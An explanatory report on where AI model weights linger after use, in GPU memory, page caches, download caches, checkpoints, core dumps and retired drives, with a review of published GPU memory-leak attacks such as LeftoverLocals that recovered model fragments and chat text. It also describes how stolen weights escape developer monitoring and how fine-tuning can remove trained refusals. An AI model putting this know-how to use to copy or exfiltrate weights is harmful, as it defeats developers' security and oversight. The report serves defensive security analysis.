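# Residual AI model weights in GPU memory, on drives and in retired hardware

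## What does it mean for model weights to be left behind?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model does with any input. A large language model may have a trillion of them. To run the model, an operator copies the weights from a drive into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and keeps them there while the model is in use. Some copies disappear when the job ends, but others remain, and one on a drive can last for years afterward.

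Residual data is data that someone can still read from memory or storage after its user has finished with it or deleted it. Engineers also call this remanence. People have long sold computers with their letters still on the disk. Model weights are unusual because a complete copy is so valuable to whoever finds it, and because it is so large that many of the places where it might remain can hold only part of it.

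### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, describes a model's weights as the combined result of all its expensive inputs: computing power, training data and the developer's own improvements to the algorithms. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can use such a model without paying for all of that again, and needs only two other things.

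Running leftover weights takes computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the structure the developer fixed before training began, such as how many layers the model has and how they connect. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a repackaged download of an open model, includes a description of the architecture in the same files as the weights. A leftover file in a format like that would also include the description, though one in a closed developer's internal format might not.

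Most of a developer's safeguards are not part of the weights. A company that sells access to a model can screen requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but these measures run on the company's servers, outside the model. Someone who steals the weights can therefore abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring", according to RAND. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Mistral, a French developer, reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average. But Mistral publishes the weights of Large 4 and advertises the freedom to customize the model as a reason to choose it. Anyone who has a model's weights can train them further, which can undo the refusals, so trained refusals are weak protection against someone who wants to remove them.

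A developer cannot take back a copy of its weights once someone else has it. RAND reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably by 2024, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both appeared online as files and did not come from old hardware. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of weights that a developer has deliberately published, so leftover weights are a problem only for models that someone is trying to keep closed.

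### How large a copy is

The size of a copy follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (the learned numbers) and the space that each one takes:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits each. Reducing the number of bits per parameter, called quantization, loses some precision, which operators accept because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model, needs about 75% less GPU memory and disk space than the 16-bit original, consistent with these figures.

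Closed developers rarely publish parameter counts, and RAND had only an outside estimate when it put GPT-4's size in the terabytes. Sizes are easier to establish for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, so the figures above apply to it directly. Mistral released the weights in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 1.4 TB by the formula.

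The real files are somewhat larger. The repackaged download of Kimi K3 is about 1.56 TB, spread over 34 files. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights and so averages 4.25 bits per weight. That brings the total to 1.49 TB. The remaining difference is probably because the files store some parts of the model at higher precision. An error of a tenth hardly matters when judging whether a copy fits somewhere.

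During use, a model's weights have to fit in GPU memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

| Copy | Size | Most that one 80 GB GPU can hold | Fewest such GPUs for the whole copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4% | 25 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 16% | 7 |
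| 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 6% | 18 |

These are upper limits, since a working GPU also needs room for the data the model is processing. Newer GPUs have more memory, which raises the percentages. Still, someone who recovered every byte from one H100 would have at most a twenty-fifth of the 16-bit copy, which will not run without the rest.

A drive with more than 2 TB of free space, however, can hold the entire 16-bit copy, and server drives that large are common.

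Network monitoring won't detect model weights that leave a building on a drive, whether the drive is in a bag or on a pallet. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable for theft over a network, where a transfer of terabytes should be noticeable, but not for a copy that is already on a drive.

### Switched off, deleted, erased

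GPU memory, like the main memory of an ordinary server, is volatile, meaning it holds data only while it has power. Drives are persistent, meaning they keep their contents when the power is off.

When someone unplugs a machine and ships it across the country, its memory generally loses its contents. But a cloud server can stay on for months while one customer's job follows another, and the end of a job does not cut the power. The old contents stay in memory until something overwrites them.

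A similar gap separates deleting from erasing. To delete data is to remove the reference to it. When an operator deletes a file, the file system drops the entry that recorded where the file was and marks the space as free, while the bytes themselves can remain until new data lands on them. Memory works in much the same way: a finished program hands its memory back, and the system notes that the region is available. To erase data is to remove the data itself, for instance by overwriting it. So a 2 TB file of weights can vanish from every directory listing in an instant and still be on the drive, all of it. (How long it survives there depends on the drive, and solid-state drives complicate the picture in both directions.)

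Even erasure is a matter of degree. The 2025 edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Under that definition, whether a drive is clean depends on who might try to read it and how hard they might try.

### Who might find a copy

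The first party that might recover leftover weights is another tenant, meaning a customer or user who shares the machine, at the same time or in turn. Tenants can reach the machine only through software, so the danger lies in live memory that nobody cleared. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) considers this risk in its analysis of the H100. An attacker who controls the host machine can detach a GPU from one virtual machine (the software computer that a cloud customer rents) and attach it to another, and whatever remains in the GPU may then reveal information from the earlier job. According to Wang and Oswald, GPUs historically lacked the strict separation between users that CPUs have long enforced, which left them more exposed to leaks of leftover data.

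An insider, such as an administrator at the developer or the cloud company, is better placed to recover leftover weights, because insiders may be able to reach both live memory and drives and can recognize what they find. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders. That admission covers theft of every kind, not just theft of leftover copies.

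A repair or disposal contractor usually receives a server, or parts of one, with the power off, so little can be recovered from volatile memory and the drives matter more. A second-hand buyer also gets the hardware powered off, but has more time to examine it and no contract with the developer. Neither is necessarily looking for weights, and a buyer who finds a terabyte of unlabelled numbers may simply format the drive.

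The tenant needs real technical skill but can get only part of a large model from one GPU. On an H100, that is at most 4% of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, or 16% at 4 bits. The contractor needs little skill to remove a drive and may get the whole model, provided that the drive held a full copy and that the copy was unencrypted or its key is still accessible. This describes who could get a copy and is not evidence that anyone has.

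### Trusted hardware

Proposals for technical guarantees about weights often involve a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed so that even the machine's owner and administrators cannot read its contents. On the H100, the TEE spans the CPU and the GPU. Data is encrypted when it moves between them, and the hardware blocks direct outside access to a protected region of GPU memory. Data inside that region is unencrypted, as Gu and colleagues explain, so the design depends on scrubbing (overwriting) the memory before the GPU goes to its next user.

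Attestation is a signed report that identifies a piece of hardware and the firmware and settings it is running. On the H100, the signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and the customer's software can check the report before using the GPU. The report covers one device at one time, so it doesn't show what has happened to every copy of a model.

Both features also require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Wang and Oswald note that the security of a TEE depends on this trust and is hard to prove rigorously, unlike that of purely cryptographic methods.

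### Checking a developer's claim

Developers make claims about the security of their weights, and other people rely on those claims. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a section on model weight security with an overview and a list of notable controls. Several companies have tied the security they promise to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. RAND argued in 2024 that such commitments work only if both the company and outsiders understand how its measures translate into actual security, and it proposed a five-level scale to help with this.

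Security reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on that scale. Level 3 is enough to stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. That would be weak evidence on its own, but Mehta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, saying much the same on the record.

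Leftover copies make any rating of this kind harder to check. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts research know-how, which spreads through conversations and documents, with weights, which a developer can centralize on secured servers. That comparison seems fair, since it is hard to erase an idea from an employee's memory. But centralizing the weights protects them only if the developer knows where every copy went, including those on machines that have since failed, changed hands or gone back to a cloud provider.

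A claim that model weights are protected is true only if every copy is protected. An inspector who finds the servers in use well guarded has checked only the copies that the developer knows about and chose to show. The claim could still be false even if the developer is honest, because it may have lost track of a drive that holds a copy.

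## Where do copies of the weights remain when a job ends?

A program that serves a model copies the weights several times before it answers its first request, and a training program keeps copying them for as long as it runs. Most of these copies come from documented features of common software.

### From storage to the GPU

The master copy of the weights usually sits in an object store, a network service that holds files for many machines. Ending a serving job on one server doesn't affect it. The large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default, but they normally manage the keys too, so the encryption protects less against their own staff.

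The server then downloads the files to its own drive. Many operators do this with a library from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The library keeps each download in a cache, a folder of saved files, so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the library never deletes cached files by itself, and it keeps the old version of a model when it downloads a new one. Versions share unchanged files, but retraining usually changes the weight files, so each retrained version takes up its full size again.

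Operators often convert the weights, for instance to a 4-bit version, which creates another file. The original stays on the drive unless someone removes it.

When the serving program loads the model files from the drive, Linux makes its own copy. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that the system puts the data from every file it reads into the page cache, a part of host memory (the server's main memory, separate from the GPUs'). If enough memory is free, the data stays there indefinitely, and other programs can use it without rereading the drive, according to O'Reilly's *The Page Cache*. The cache belongs to the operating system, so it outlasts the program that read the file. An ordinary user still needs permission to open the file, so this copy matters mainly to an administrator or someone who can read raw memory.

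A program can bypass the page cache with a setting called O_DIRECT, according to *Page Cache* in the Linux kernel documentation. An administrator can also empty the cache with a single command, which frees the memory but does not necessarily erase it, according to *proc_sys_vm(5)* in the Linux man-pages.

The weights travel from host memory to the GPU through transfer buffers. These are usually pinned, meaning that Linux may not move them or reuse their memory until the program frees them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends pinning because it speeds up transfers, though other programs cannot use the pinned memory. A buffer typically holds one piece of the model at a time, so at most a fragment of the weights remains in it.

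Once a model is loaded, GPU memory holds all of its weights, divided among several GPUs if one is too small. When a program finishes with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch, the framework underneath much AI software, normally keeps the block for reuse instead of returning it to the driver. A program that unloads one model and waits for the next may therefore still have the first model's weights in its memory. Whether a different program could read them after the first one exits depends on whether the memory is scrubbed first.

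The last copies are inside the GPU chip, in each compute unit's registers and small, fast local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. The unit loads a few weights at a time to multiply them. On recent GPUs, each unit's local memory holds a few hundred kilobytes, and the next calculation usually overwrites it.

Some servers pause a model without shutting the program down. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a sleep mode that operators must enable and that frees the GPUs for other work. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two levels, the first of which, Level 1, copies the weights into host memory so that the model can restart quickly. The model then looks idle and its GPUs are released, but all of its weights are still in host memory.

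Level 2 discards the weights but keeps nearly everything else the program set up while loading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash spread over four GPUs, it frees 80 GiB on each GPU and backs up 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The backup can include data computed from the old weights and any weights the operator chose to preserve. According to the documentation, the discarded weights have undefined contents after the model wakes, so a program cannot rely on what it finds there, which is a weaker guarantee than overwriting.

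### What a training run adds

Large training runs fail often, so they save checkpoints. A checkpoint usually contains the weights and the optimizer state, which is extra data that the training method keeps for every parameter. Lecture slides by Bhatele and Nichols put this state at 12 bytes per parameter in a common setup, with 4 bytes each for the parameter itself and two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore have 12 TB of optimizer state. Of that, 4 TB is a complete 32-bit copy of the weights, so someone who found only the optimizer state would also have the model.

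Saving a checkpoint can create two copies, one in host memory and one in lasting storage. *MegaScale* (2024), an account by the Chinese company ByteDance of training on more than 10,000 GPUs, describes a system that does this. Each GPU process first writes its state to host memory, which takes several seconds, and then training continues. The lasting copy goes to HDFS, a file system spread over many machines. Such systems commonly keep several replicas of each piece of data.

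Other designs keep checkpoints in the memory of neighboring machines, because writing to remote storage is slow. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) surveys several. One called Gemini (unrelated to Google's models) saves checkpoints to host memory and chooses which machines hold them so that a failure destroys as few as possible. Another, REFT, can place the model's state in an in-memory database such as Redis. REFT also adds redundant data, as a RAID disk array does, so that the surviving machines can rebuild what a failed one held. Redis runs as a separate program, so its copy can remain after the training program exits.

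Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *TierCheck*. Their system keeps small differential checkpoints, which record changes, in the memory of the local machine and its peers, and moves the full base checkpoints to remote storage in the background. They tested it on models of up to 40 billion parameters. A differential checkpoint is of little use without its base, so someone could get the model from the remote copy but not from the differential checkpoints alone.

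Training software can also use drives as an extension of memory. DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models, can move parameters and optimizer state from GPU memory to host memory or to NVMe drives (fast solid-state drives). This offloading is off by default. When an operator turns it on, the files go to a folder the operator names, according to an earlier version of Hugging Face's guide. The folder can hold the whole model if training runs on a single machine, but when training is spread across many machines, each normally gets a share of the model.

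Until about two years ago, DeepSpeed named its offload files after memory addresses, which differ from run to run, so every run wrote a new set of files beside the old ones. The contributor who proposed changing the names, in a code change shown on the code-review site SemanticDiff, had been surprised to find the accumulated files. Separately, two of DeepSpeed's own tests used the same folder, and one could remove or recreate files that the other was still reading. The files left in a shared folder can therefore depend on which job uses it next.

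A third change fixed a bug that kept deleted files on the drive. Linux removes a deleted file's name at once but keeps its contents while any program has the file open, and a DeepSpeed file writer wasn't closing its files. According to the description on SemanticDiff, disk use stayed level when a test of the fix saved and deleted files 700 times, writing 42 TB in all. The same test without the fix filled the drive after about 60 rounds. At 60 GB a round, the drive then held roughly 3.6 TB of files that no longer appeared in any folder.

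### Copies that nobody intended

When host memory runs short, Linux can move program data to swap, a reserved area of a drive. This can include weights that a program holds in ordinary host memory, for example after offloading without pinning. Pinned buffers cannot go to swap, and the page cache does not need to, because its data is already in a file. Many operators of large servers turn swap off for performance reasons. Where it is on, Linux frees a program's swap space when the program ends but does not necessarily overwrite it.

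Hibernation writes the contents of memory to a drive so that the machine can switch off and later resume. NVIDIA's Linux driver can also save GPU memory, in an unnamed temporary file in the /tmp folder by default. NVIDIA advises leaving enough space for the combined memory of all the GPUs plus 5%. The /tmp folder is often in host memory, but NVIDIA recommends other kinds of file system for speed, and these are usually on a drive. Few operators would hibernate a server full of expensive GPUs, so this copy is more likely to be found on a researcher's workstation.

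A core dump is a file that records a program's memory when it crashes, for engineers to study afterward. By default, Linux includes the program's own memory in the dump and leaves out mapped files, which the program reads in place as if they were memory (Linux man-pages, *core(5)*, 2026). The dump would therefore normally omit the weights if the program mapped the weight file, but could include them if the program copied them into its own memory.

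On many Linux systems, systemd collects the dumps. Its *coredump.conf(5)* gives a default limit of 32 GB per dump, about 3% of a 1 TB model. Old dumps are deleted when dumps take up more than 10% of the disk, and also after a certain time. If a program crashes inside a container (a package that isolates a program and its files from the rest of the machine), the dump goes to the host machine by default, so a tenant who later deletes the container does not delete the dump. Even if an administrator chooses not to keep dumps, systemd first writes each one to disk to analyze it, unless another setting prevents this.

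GPU core dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, but once an engineer turns them on, they include GPU memory unless the engineer excludes it. *CUDA Core Dump*, by Kaichao You (2025), who works on vLLM, puts a full dump from a large model at hundreds of GiB and recommends excluding GPU memory for that reason. It also advises against enabling these dumps in production because they slow the GPU down. For jobs in containers, it suggests sending the dump to permanent storage so that it survives the container. An engineer who did this but forgot to exclude GPU memory would preserve a large part of the model. Another debugging option stops the GPU at the error, with its memory intact, until someone connects to inspect it.

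Containers start from an image made of layers stacked in order. If one build step copies the weights into an image and a later step deletes them, the earlier layer still contains them. Every machine that downloads the image also receives the weights.

Weights can remain in snapshots and backups scheduled by someone who does not know that the drive holds them. A snapshot preserves a drive's contents at one moment, so deleting a file later does not remove it from the snapshot. *Understand caching* explains that the Hugging Face cache folder carries a label that lets backup tools skip it. The label works only with tools that check for it, and it does not cover weights stored elsewhere.

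### The inventory

In the table, "whole" means one location can hold the complete model. The encryption column shows whether the software that makes the copy encrypts it by default. An operator can also encrypt the entire drive. The last column lists what makes a copy unavailable in normal use, but the bytes may remain after that, particularly on drives.

| Location | What creates the copy | Whole or fragment | Encrypted by default | What ends it |
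|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object store | Operator's upload | Whole | Yes at large cloud providers | Explicit deletion |
| Download cache | Hugging Face library | Whole, for each version | No | Explicit deletion |
| Converted file on local drive | Operator's conversion | Whole | No | Explicit deletion |
| Page cache | Linux, on reading a file | Whole if memory allows | No | Command to empty it, demand for memory, reboot or power loss |
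| Transfer buffers | Loading onto a GPU | Fragment | No, except in modes such as the H100's confidential computing | Process exit |
| Host memory | vLLM level 1 sleep; DeepSpeed offloading | Whole, or one machine's share | No | Process exit |
| GPU memory | Loading the model | Whole across the GPUs | No | Process exit releases it; scrubbing or power loss clears it |
| Local memory and registers | Each calculation | Fragment | No | Next calculation or power loss |
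| Stored checkpoint | Training program | Whole, often with optimizer state | No | Explicit deletion |
| Checkpoint in other machines' memory | Systems such as Gemini, REFT and TierCheck | Usually a share, or changes only | No | Exit of the process holding it, reboot or power loss |
| Offload files on NVMe drives | DeepSpeed, if enabled | Whole, or one machine's share | No | Explicit deletion, or a later job using the folder |
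| Swap | Linux, when memory is short | Fragment | No | Process exit |
| Saved GPU memory during hibernation | NVIDIA driver, if configured | Up to everything on the machine's GPUs | No | Resuming |
| Ordinary core dump | Program crash | Fragment, up to 32 GB under systemd | No | Automatic clean-up or explicit deletion |
| GPU core dump | GPU error, if enabled | Up to everything the process held on the GPU | No | Explicit deletion |
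| Container image layer | Build step that copies weights | Whole | No | Deletion from every registry and machine |
| Snapshot or backup | Schedule or administrator | Whole | Depends on the service | Expiry or explicit deletion |
| Storage replica | Storage system | Whole across the system | Usually as the original | Deletion of the original |

### What closed developers do

The table describes public tools, mostly at their usual settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run private systems and publish little about how they load, save and delete weights. ByteDance's account of *MegaScale* is a useful exception, but it dates from 2024 and covers only training.

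Some of the entries must apply to every developer. A GPU needs the weights in its memory to use them, and a training run on thousands of GPUs that never saved its progress would have to start again after a serious failure. It is therefore safe to infer that closed developers have copies in GPU memory and a series of stored checkpoints.

Copies on the drives of serving machines are less certain. A developer can stream weights from network storage directly into memory without writing a file to the local drive, and a careful operator can turn off swap and core dumps. The public documentation shows that these copies can arise, but not how often they do at any particular company. It is reasonable to expect a few even at a careful company, since one engineer can enable GPU dumps on a machine while looking for a bug.

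### Counting the copies on one server

Suppose an operator rents a server with eight GPUs of 192 GB each, 2 TB of host memory and an 8 TB drive to serve a model whose files total 1 TB. These figures are illustrative, but real servers also have far more storage on their drives than memory on their GPUs. Bhatele and Nichols list an older NVIDIA machine, the DGX-2, with 512 GB of GPU memory, 1.5 TB of host memory and 30 TB of NVMe storage.

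The operator downloads the model with the Hugging Face library, which puts 1 TB on the drive. The serving program reads the files, and Linux keeps another 1 TB in the page cache because there is room. The program then divides the weights among the GPUs, 125 GB to each. The totals below count only complete copies on the server itself, not the fragments in buffers and inside the chips.

| Location | While the model is running | After the program exits, with power on | After the power has been off |
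|---|---|---|---|
| Download cache on the drive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Page cache | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPU memory | 1, in eight parts | 0 or 1, depending on scrubbing | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

If the cloud company only stops the program before reassigning the server, the next user's machine still contains at least two complete copies of the weights. Whether that user can reach them depends on how the company separates its tenants. Even if the company turns the power off and the operator deletes the cache folder, up to 1 TB of weights may still be on the drive.

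The total depends on how the operator used the server. Downloading two retrained versions of the model during the rental would bring the cache to 3 TB. Level 1 sleep would put another 1 TB in host memory, and Linux would probably have to drop part of the page cache to make room. If GPU dumps were enabled and all eight serving processes crashed, the dumps could add another complete copy to the drive, in eight files of at least 125 GB each.

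The weights also remain outside the server. The object store still has the original, and any snapshot the cloud company took of the drive during the rental also contains the weights. A popular model runs on many servers at once, so an operator with 500 servers like this one would have 500 drives to account for, each with a complete copy.

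## Can another program read weights left in GPU memory?

A program can read what an earlier program left in GPU memory if nothing has overwritten it. Researchers have demonstrated this since 2013 on GPUs from several makers. They have recovered test patterns, parts of an encryption key, traces of web pages, chat responses and small pieces of publicly available models, but no published experiment has recovered a complete secret model this way.

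### How memory changes hands

When a program requests ordinary memory, Linux and Windows fill it with zeros first, so the program cannot see what the previous one stored there. A GPU has its own memory, which its driver (the software that controls the GPU) manages separately. According to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), GPUs did not guarantee that memory would be cleared this way.

If the driver gives a finished program's memory to a second program without clearing it, the second program can read any weights left there until it overwrites them. It needs no password or special rights, because the memory is now assigned to it.

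A leak from GPU memory could expose far more of a model than a leak from the chip's small local memory or registers.

### The first experiments

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) tested two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 (Fermi generation) and a GeForce GT 640 (the newer Kepler generation). One program reserved four blocks of GPU memory, filled them with a known sequence of numbers and ended. A second program then reserved four blocks of the same size and copied out their contents without writing anything first. On both cards, the second program recovered exactly what the first had stored. When it reserved a different amount of memory, it recovered only part of the data.

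The second program recovered all four blocks when it ran after the first, but they totaled only 256 KB. In a more realistic test, two programs competed for the GPU. One encrypted a 4 KB text over and over while the other repeatedly reserved all the GPU memory it could get and searched it. The search found the text or part of the key in about 30% of attempts on the Kepler card and 12% on the Fermi card. The attacker also had to know in advance what to look for.

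An attacker using this method sees only what was in memory when the previous program finished. Di Pietro and colleagues counted that as a limitation, since the final state of many calculations is harmless. This limitation does not protect a model that is serving users, because its weights stay the same from the first request to the last.

The second program could read all of the local memory, but only while the first was still running, because NVIDIA's software zeroed local memory before a program exited. Registers leaked only on the Kepler card. When a program there requested more registers than the chip had, the GPU put the overflow in GPU memory, some of which another program was still using. The attack therefore read memory in use rather than leftovers. Running it ten times as often produced ten times as much data.

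AMD's GPUs had the same basic flaw. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that neither company's GPUs cleared memory before handing it to a new program. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes leaks on server, consumer and mobile GPUs. It also explains that attackers knew where to look for leftover data on older GPUs because these kept giving out the same memory addresses.

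Makers probably left out the clearing step because it takes time. Di Pietro and colleagues found that clearing time rose in proportion to the amount of GPU memory. Zeroing the much smaller local memory took under 2 milliseconds.

NVIDIA has evidently changed its practice since then. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that NVIDIA's software zeroed freed memory on an RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and cloud servers. This finding covers only one model of card, and data-center GPUs have their own scrubbing procedures.

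### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a leak of local memory that the security company disclosed in January 2024. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-4969 in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws.

The test for this leak used two programs. A "writer" filled local memory with a known value, and a "listener" repeatedly copied out whatever local memory already contained. If the known value turned up in the listener's copy, the GPU was leaking. The listener can be less than ten lines long, and an ordinary user can run it. The victim has almost no way to notice, because GPUs do not log or check this kind of reading.

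Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers, and had given the makers 125 days to respond before it published.

| Maker | Test result | Maker's position in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leak | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware patch for some devices |
| AMD | Leak | No fix yet |
| Imagination | No leak | Google saw the leak on other Imagination devices; fix released December 2023 |
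| NVIDIA | No leak | Confirmed that its devices did not have the flaw |
| Intel | No leak | No response |
| Arm | Unexplained data, but not the known value | Concluded that the data did not come from a leak |

Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA may have been unaffected because earlier research had alerted the company to such leaks. However, as the Imagination case shows, finding no leak on one or two of a maker's devices does not prove that its other devices are unaffected.

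### How much of the model leaked

The most detailed results come from an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card. It has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, and the listener could copy all of it every time it ran:

84 × 64 KB ≈ 5.5 MB per launch

The victim program was llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, with a 7-billion-parameter model called WizardLM. The model has about 33 layers, which the GPU works through one at a time, leaving data in local memory after each:

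33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB per query

Only part of this was weights. For each layer, about 2.5 MB came from the weights and about 2.5 MB from the data that the model was processing:

33 × 2.5 MB ≈ 80 MB of weights per query

The 80 MB of leaked weights was at most 1.7% of the model. Models of this type have about 6.7 billion parameters, and this version stores each in about 5.5 bits, so the whole file is about 4.6 GB. The leaked share may be lower, because software often expands compressed weights to 16 or 32 bits before multiplying them. At 32 bits each, 80 MB holds only 20 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model.

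An attacker who listened for longer to collect the rest would probably get many of the same pieces again, because local memory holds whatever each compute unit loaded last, and a GPU tends to go through a layer in much the same order each time. If every query leaked a different 80 MB, about 58 queries would cover the file. Trail of Bits did not try to collect a whole model, and judged the weights of the final layer alone, at about 128 MB, too large to steal in full.

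Larger models would leak a smaller share, because local memory does not grow with the model. If a trillion-parameter model had 100 layers and each leaked the same 2.5 MB, one query would leak 250 MB out of 2 TB, or one part in 8,000.

### From fragments to a conversation

The researchers used a two-stage attack to recover the model's responses in a chat. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), the paper version of the disclosure, states that the attack works only if the victim is using an open model that the attacker can also obtain.

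The attacker first identifies the model. Trail of Bits considered 80 MB of weights enough to recognize a model available on a site such as Hugging Face, and assumed this step would be straightforward. The attacker then downloads the complete model from that site.

Next, the attacker listens for the last layer, which produces the next word. This layer multiplies its weights by a list of numbers that is only about 4 KB, small enough to fit into local memory, so the listener can copy all of it. The attacker multiplies this copy by the downloaded weights and gets the same word as the victim.

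The recovered text was readable, but some words were missing or repeated, and others were replaced by similar ones, such as "Facebook" for another company's name. The researchers had swapped llama.cpp's multiplication routine for a more typical one because the original stored different data in local memory. They believed a more complicated attack would work without this change, but they did not demonstrate it.

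None of this gives an attacker a secret model. An attacker needs something to compare the fragments with to identify a model, and nobody can download the missing 98% of a closed model. The people most at risk were users of open models, whose private conversations could be exposed.

The attacker also had to run a listening program on the same machine while the victim's program ran. Trail of Bits saw leaks between users of a shared Linux server and between containers on one machine. It thought large cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU this way, but had no conclusive evidence. On phones, the listening program worked only when it ran beside the victim's app or when the user switched quickly between the two. Code in web pages read only zeros, because browsers initialize the memory first.

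GPU local memory loses its contents without power, so LeftoverLocals is evidence of leakage between programs on a running machine, not of weights surviving in retired hardware.

### A wipe that came too late

Some AMD users already had a driver that cleared local memory. It came from Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, and ran a small wiping program on the GPU after each calculation. The leak was still possible because the wipe was a separate program.

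A GPU queues the programs it has to run and typically finishes one before it starts the next. Another user's program, the listener, could therefore run after the calculation but before the program that wipes the memory. The listener would copy the data before the wipe, and an inspector who looked at the memory afterward would find only zeros.

Trail of Bits says the solution is to make the calculation and the wipe a single step that no other program can interrupt. Programmers can do this themselves by adding instructions at the end of each GPU program that overwrite the local memory it used with zeros. This is hard in practice because much GPU code is deep inside libraries that the user did not write, and a compiler (which translates code for the GPU) may delete the added instructions because nothing later reads the zeros.

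AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes the company's fix, a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once.

The updates were also slow to arrive. AMD released the first in May 2024, including one for the MI300X, a data-center GPU for AI. The driver that protects virtual machines from each other on the older MI210 followed in June 2025. For some consumer cards, AMD was still aiming to release updates in October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure. Even with current drivers, an AMD GPU may leak data if several users share it and nobody has switched the mode on.

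### Later leaks

In February 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw that matters more for weights, because it involves GPU memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* explains that some Linux drivers did not clear this memory sufficiently, so a malicious program could read values left behind by another program on the same GPU. Lee and colleagues had reported essentially the same problem on AMD's GPUs in 2014. Some of the LeftoverLocals researchers found the flaw disclosed in 2025, as did a separate pair of researchers.

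The flaw affected several generations of Radeon cards, as well as processors with built-in graphics. One of these cards, the RX 7900 XT, has 20 GB of memory, more than four times the size of the 4.6 GB WizardLM file. In principle, a program that received this memory uncleared could have read a complete small model. AMD does not report how much data the researchers recovered or whether any of it was weights.

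Linux's built-in drivers have included a fix since version 6.10, and AMD's own Linux software for Radeon cards has included one since May 2025. AMD lists its Instinct data-center GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as unaffected, and believes that products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, were also unaffected. The flaw therefore matters more to people who run models on workstations than to large developers, although the list of affected products included three Radeon PRO cards for data centers.

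*Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) found that Apple and Qualcomm GPUs did not clear registers after a program finished. NVIDIA's GPUs leaked too, but only values that the earlier program had last written to memory. A program serving a model mostly reads its weights and writes its results, so on NVIDIA's GPUs this leak probably exposes results far more often than weights.

Pustelnik and colleagues used the leak to reconstruct a language model's output and some of the intermediate data of image-recognition networks. Their attack, like LeftoverLocals, generally assumed that the attacker already had the victim's model. Registers also hold very little data. On Qualcomm's GPUs, a program can use at most 256 four-byte registers per thread. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* acknowledges a similar problem on AMD's GPUs and offers the same optional mode as a fix.

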